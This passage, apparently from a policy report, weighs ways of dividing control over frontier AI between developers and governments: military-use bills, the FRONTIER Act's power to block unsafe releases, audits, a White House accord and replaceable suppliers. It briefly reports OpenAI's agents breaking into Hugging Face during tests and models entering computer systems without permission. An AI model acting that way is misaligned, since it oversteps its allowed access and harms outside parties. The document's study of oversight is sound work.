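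The accident records of governments and companies are not entirely comparable, because Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to speak publicly. An accident that harmed nobody outside OpenAI might have stayed secret too. A law could require companies and government laboratories to report accidents, but a state is usually less willing to enforce such a law against itself.

How to weigh these points depends heavily on which disaster seems most likely. The Forethought researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race, if a merger would actually slow it. The researchers also admit they may have underestimated how hard it is to secure or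 regulate several companies.

The note predates the events of 2026, which have probably strengthened its main worry, that a single project could ignore its checks and balances once it had become very powerful. In 2026 the government designated a private company without taking some of the steps that Congress had required first. That company could sue, but employees of a state-owned laboratory would find it much harder to challenge a similar order.

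### Depending on another country's government

Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June export order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The order at first made no exception for allies, and without published criteria, allies could not judge their own risk of losing access.

American policy had already changed abruptly. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. Eighteen close allies got the best terms, while others, including Poland, a NATO member, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration cancelled the scheme four months later, before most of it had taken effect. A Polish company planning a data centre would have had to change its plans twice in half a year.

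The Pentagon's designation created a different problem for allies. Rosen points out that NATO countries and America's closest intelligence partners had built Claude into systems they share with the United States. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets the model mainly through Palantir. These governments had no part in the dispute, but they might have to remove Claude from shared systems, and it wasn't clear who would pay or how long they would have.

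A government that hosts the world's main AI services may also be able to watch what others do with them. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow this idea from research on financial networks, where a state at the centre can cut others off or monitor their traffic. If a foreign ministry used an American model to draft its negotiating position, an American agency might try to get the draft from the company that stored the prompts.

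When one state controls a technology, its allies may build their own version. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, though allied with the United States for decades, built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

An AI version of Galileo would be much harder to sustain. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of keeping up with the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a country could match today's best model for $1 billion, matching the best model three years from now would cost $8 billion to $43 billion. They also estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. Most countries will therefore remain dependent on others.

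Foreign customers who switched to Chinese suppliers would still face this risk, because Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models. Private companies can cut customers off too, as OpenAI threatened to do to Cursor. But OpenAI gave Cursor more than two months' notice, while the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. A law that required notice and published criteria would reduce the danger for foreign customers, though a government could still write an exception for emergencies and decide for itself what counts as one.

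## How could control be divided between developers and governments?

Controlling a model involves separate powers to approve, refuse, inspect and stop a use or release. One body can hold all four, or a law or contract can divide them among several. In 2026, Americans proposed or tried at least five ways of dividing them. None of the five requires the government to approve every model before its release.

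| Arrangement | Who approves | Who may refuse | Who inspects | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal limits on military use and surveillance | Commanders, within the limits | Congress, by banning a use in advance | The Pentagon's own testing office | Congress, or a court if a case reaches one |
| Power to block unsafe releases | The developer | The Commerce Secretary | Private verifiers with a government licence | The Commerce Secretary, subject to court review |
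| Independent audit | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor or evaluator | The developer |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | The developer |
| Several replaceable suppliers | The military | Each developer, for its own model | The military, through its own records | The military, by switching models |

### Legal limits on military use and surveillance

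If Congress banned a use of AI, an "all lawful uses" clause would no longer permit it, and suppliers would not have to negotiate the ban into their contracts. Several Democrats proposed such bans after the Pentagon designated Anthropic. The AI Guardrails Act, introduced on 17 March, would stop the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, spying on Americans with AI, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin (2026).

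The bill itself seems looser than that. Responsible Statecraft quotes it as forbidding autonomous killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", and says it forbids spying on people in the United States without a legal reason. The Pentagon could argue that it has a legal reason whenever it lawfully buys someone's location records, the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic.

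Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would go further by banning the use of AI to choose nuclear targets as well as to launch nuclear weapons. No other lawmaker had signed on when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Another bill, described by MeriTalk, would protect whistleblowers and apply its limits to the Pentagon's support for other agencies. Without the second provision, the Pentagon might be able to act on behalf of a police agency in ways the bill would otherwise prohibit.

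These bills mattered mostly as sources for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. It mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and shut them down, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

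Rosen notes that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons is only internal policy. The draft would make it law, so the department could no longer change it alone. This would also strengthen OpenAI's contract, whose limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on the department's policy.

If this draft had been law in February, Anthropic and the Pentagon would still have had much to disagree about. The law might have allowed a weapon that an officer can watch and switch off, even if nobody approves each shot, while Anthropic's limit covered weapons with no human in the loop. The draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, so Anthropic would have had a better reason to drop its limit on weapons than to drop its limit on surveillance.

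Legal limits are hard to update as the technology changes, though Congress can revise them through the annual defence bill. Someone must also check that the limits are followed. For this, the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Surveillance is even harder to check, because people can't sue an agency if they don't know it has profiled them.

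By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*), so the limits could still change or disappear.

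### A power to block unsafe releases

The most detailed proposal for a blocking power is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk":

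- A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
- Every order must give its reasons and say what the developer has to do to get it lifted.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

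The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a high bar for a catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available".

In June, this would have forced Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain how the Amazon bypass could lead to a disaster on that scale. Anthropic would have answered that the flaws were already known and that weaker models could find them too. The first point would probably have been stronger, because the bill excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. Anthropic could still have argued that help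 from a downloadable Chinese model is publicly available, so a court might have had to decide what the phrase means.

The bill might not have put Claude Fable 5 back on sale any sooner, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the actual shutdown lasted 18. But Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to fix, and the public would have had a better chance of learning whether the government had a good reason for the shutdown.

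The bill also bars federal officials from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of June, but an official could still use export law as before by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a model will reach a foreign intelligence service. Lutnick's public explanation already referred to "diversion risks".

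If a developer earned a third of its $65 billion annual revenue from the blocked model, a mistaken 45-day order would cost it about $2.7 billion, minus whatever customers spent on its older models instead. The high bar makes such mistakes less likely, but it also prevents the Secretary from using this power against a model that does serious harm in many small incidents.

The bill is unlikely to pass in its original form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other, Republican Jay Obernolte. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate, and President Trump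 could veto any bill that passes.

### Independent audit

The FRONTIER Act would also require two kinds of audit. Every large developer would need an annual check that it is following its published safety plan. A developer with a weak plan could pass this check by following it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

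"Good enough" means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is very hard to measure. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major cyberattack, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

The verifier could see unredacted records at any time but couldn't stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who would decide what to do. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be badly protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give it a reason to look for faults, which matters because the developer chooses its own verifier and could otherwise pick a lenient one.

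Some states have their own rules or proposals. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. This is aimed at laws such as Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the summary from Trahan's office. Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

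California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give the developer of a certified model a defence if someone sued it over an injury. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. AB 1405 might survive even the original FRONTIER Act, because that bill limits only what states can require of developers.

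In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, before any law required it. Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors have three advantages the evaluators lack: a bank cannot cut off their pay for disagreeing, they can escalate step by step from a question to an order, and as a last step they can freeze a product or block a dividend.

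Rosenbacke and colleagues instead propose a team paid from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to. A team member who does not report to the chief executive could halt certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The developer could grant this power by contract, without a new law. But a company that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw from the contract, so they think the arrangement will eventually need a law to last.

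An embedded evaluator might have helped before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but only with a specific duty to follow up early signs of trouble and the power to pause the tests while doing so. OpenAI's own engineers had missed the significance of those signs, and an outsider reading the same logs could have missed it too.

The power to stop something isn't enough if nobody uses it. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Evaluators with the same access as employees also create a security risk, since they are additional insiders who could leak a developer's research or help someone steal its model weights.

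### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

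The monitoring must cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems without permission, which had caused trouble for both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor requires a single method of testing. One company could therefore hire a much stricter auditor than another, and both would still comply.

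The accord is a voluntary promise, so nobody can enforce it. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, Trump called it morally binding. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might break consumer protection or securities law, but one that openly left the accord would face only bad publicity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, although her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them.

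The government has followed up, though slowly. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on some dates, which The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

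The accord costs the companies little beyond salaries and auditors' fees, which probably helps explain why six competitors signed it. It did not settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its designation as a supply chain risk, and the government was still defending that designation in court in November. The companies agreed to control their models, but the accord doesn't limit what the government can demand from the companies.

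### Several replaceable suppliers

A government that can easily change suppliers has less reason to threaten one. Wei and Shu propose that military buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. To pass, the military would need not only a second contract but also software that converts every model's answers into a common format, so that the rest of the system doesn't depend on one model's quirks. It would also need a way to return to an earlier version of a model and a plan for working with no model at all.

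A developer could still refuse to sell its model, but it would have no say over the rest of the system, because the military's own software would apply the rules and keep the records. Allies could use different models, as long as they agreed on how to record and approve decisions.

If the Pentagon had already been running a tested replacement on its classified networks, it could have let its agreement with Anthropic end in February without a six-month phase-out, and it would have had no practical need to threaten the company with the Defense Production Act. It might still have designated Anthropic, since Judge Lin found that officials were partly punishing the company for its public criticism, and a replacement would not have removed that motive.

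The Pentagon would have to pay for testing and maintaining replacement models it might rarely use, and soldiers would have to practise with them. The replacements might also fail together. If three models each had a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable in a crisis, and the causes were unrelated, all three would be unavailable about once in 8,000 crises. If all three ran in the same cloud, and that cloud had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a crisis, they would all be unavailable about once in 100.

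This arrangement protects a developer's right to refuse but makes the refusal less effective. If the Pentagon could replace a developer's model in an afternoon, that developer would be safer from coercion than Anthropic was, but would have much less influence over what the Pentagon did next.

### One lever each

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control of frontier AI should be "polycentric", with several partly independent bodies that each have a different power and watch one another. A laboratory can publish who inside it can stop a release. A legislature can attach conditions to a military budget, and investors can withhold money. A hospital can refuse to buy a model until the supplier says who checked it. Each can start without waiting for the others, and a president who wanted to remove a safeguard couldn't do so by pressuring just one of them.

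The paper doesn't claim to show that this would work. It offers fifty historical examples, from bank supervisors to football referees, as illustrations rather than evidence. Three of its authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

The main weakness of divided control is that it can slow releases down. If five bodies all had to approve a release, and each wrongly rejected a safe model 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would block about 41 per cent of safe models. If each body took three weeks and they worked in turn, a safe model would wait 15 weeks. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four to seven months, so the developer would lose much of its lead before it could sell the model.

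The delay comes from giving every body the same veto, which the argument for separate levers doesn't require. In the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can inspect and warn, only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model, and a court can overrule the Secretary. A safe model therefore faces one possible veto, with a time limit. But nothing stops a dangerous model if the Secretary is timid or too close to the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce that risk by giving the supervisor a short emergency stop, which only an independent body could extend.

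It can also be unclear who is responsible when a model causes harm. If an auditor passes the model, a board committee accepts the audit and the Commerce Department does nothing, each can blame the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each important decision, with a record of any warnings that person received. They also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act.

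Recording which official made each decision would help, but it might make officials too cautious. An official who allows a model will be blamed if it helps someone attack a power grid, but hardly anyone will blame her for blocking a model that would have found a new antibiotic, because nobody will know about the antibiotic. The record would have to include the likely benefits lost by a refusal as well as the risks of an approval.

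### Which pressures the arrangements address

Most of these proposals respond to the conflicts with the US government and do much less about copying. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a plan for protecting unpublished weights, and any frontier developer to report a theft. But a rival that distils a model takes only its answers, and the bill's definition of a safety incident doesn't mention those. The bill counts publishing a model's weights as a major change that requires a new risk assessment. That assessment could prevent a bad decision, but the developer couldn't recall the weights once they were published.

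| Arrangement | Pressure from states | Pressure from customers and rivals | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal limits on military use and surveillance | Strong help, because the limits bind the Pentagon whatever its contracts say | Some help, because a military customer can't escape the limits by changing supplier | None |
| Power to block unsafe releases | Some help, because an order needs reasons and a court can review it | Some help, because competing developers face the same rules | Little help, through rules on protecting weights |
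| Independent audit | Little help, by giving a developer evidence from an outsider | Some help, if customers prefer audited models | Little help, if auditors check security |
| White House accord | None | Little help, because six companies made the same promises | None |
| Several replaceable suppliers | Some help, because the state has less reason to coerce a supplier | None, because customers can switch more easily to a less strict rival | None |
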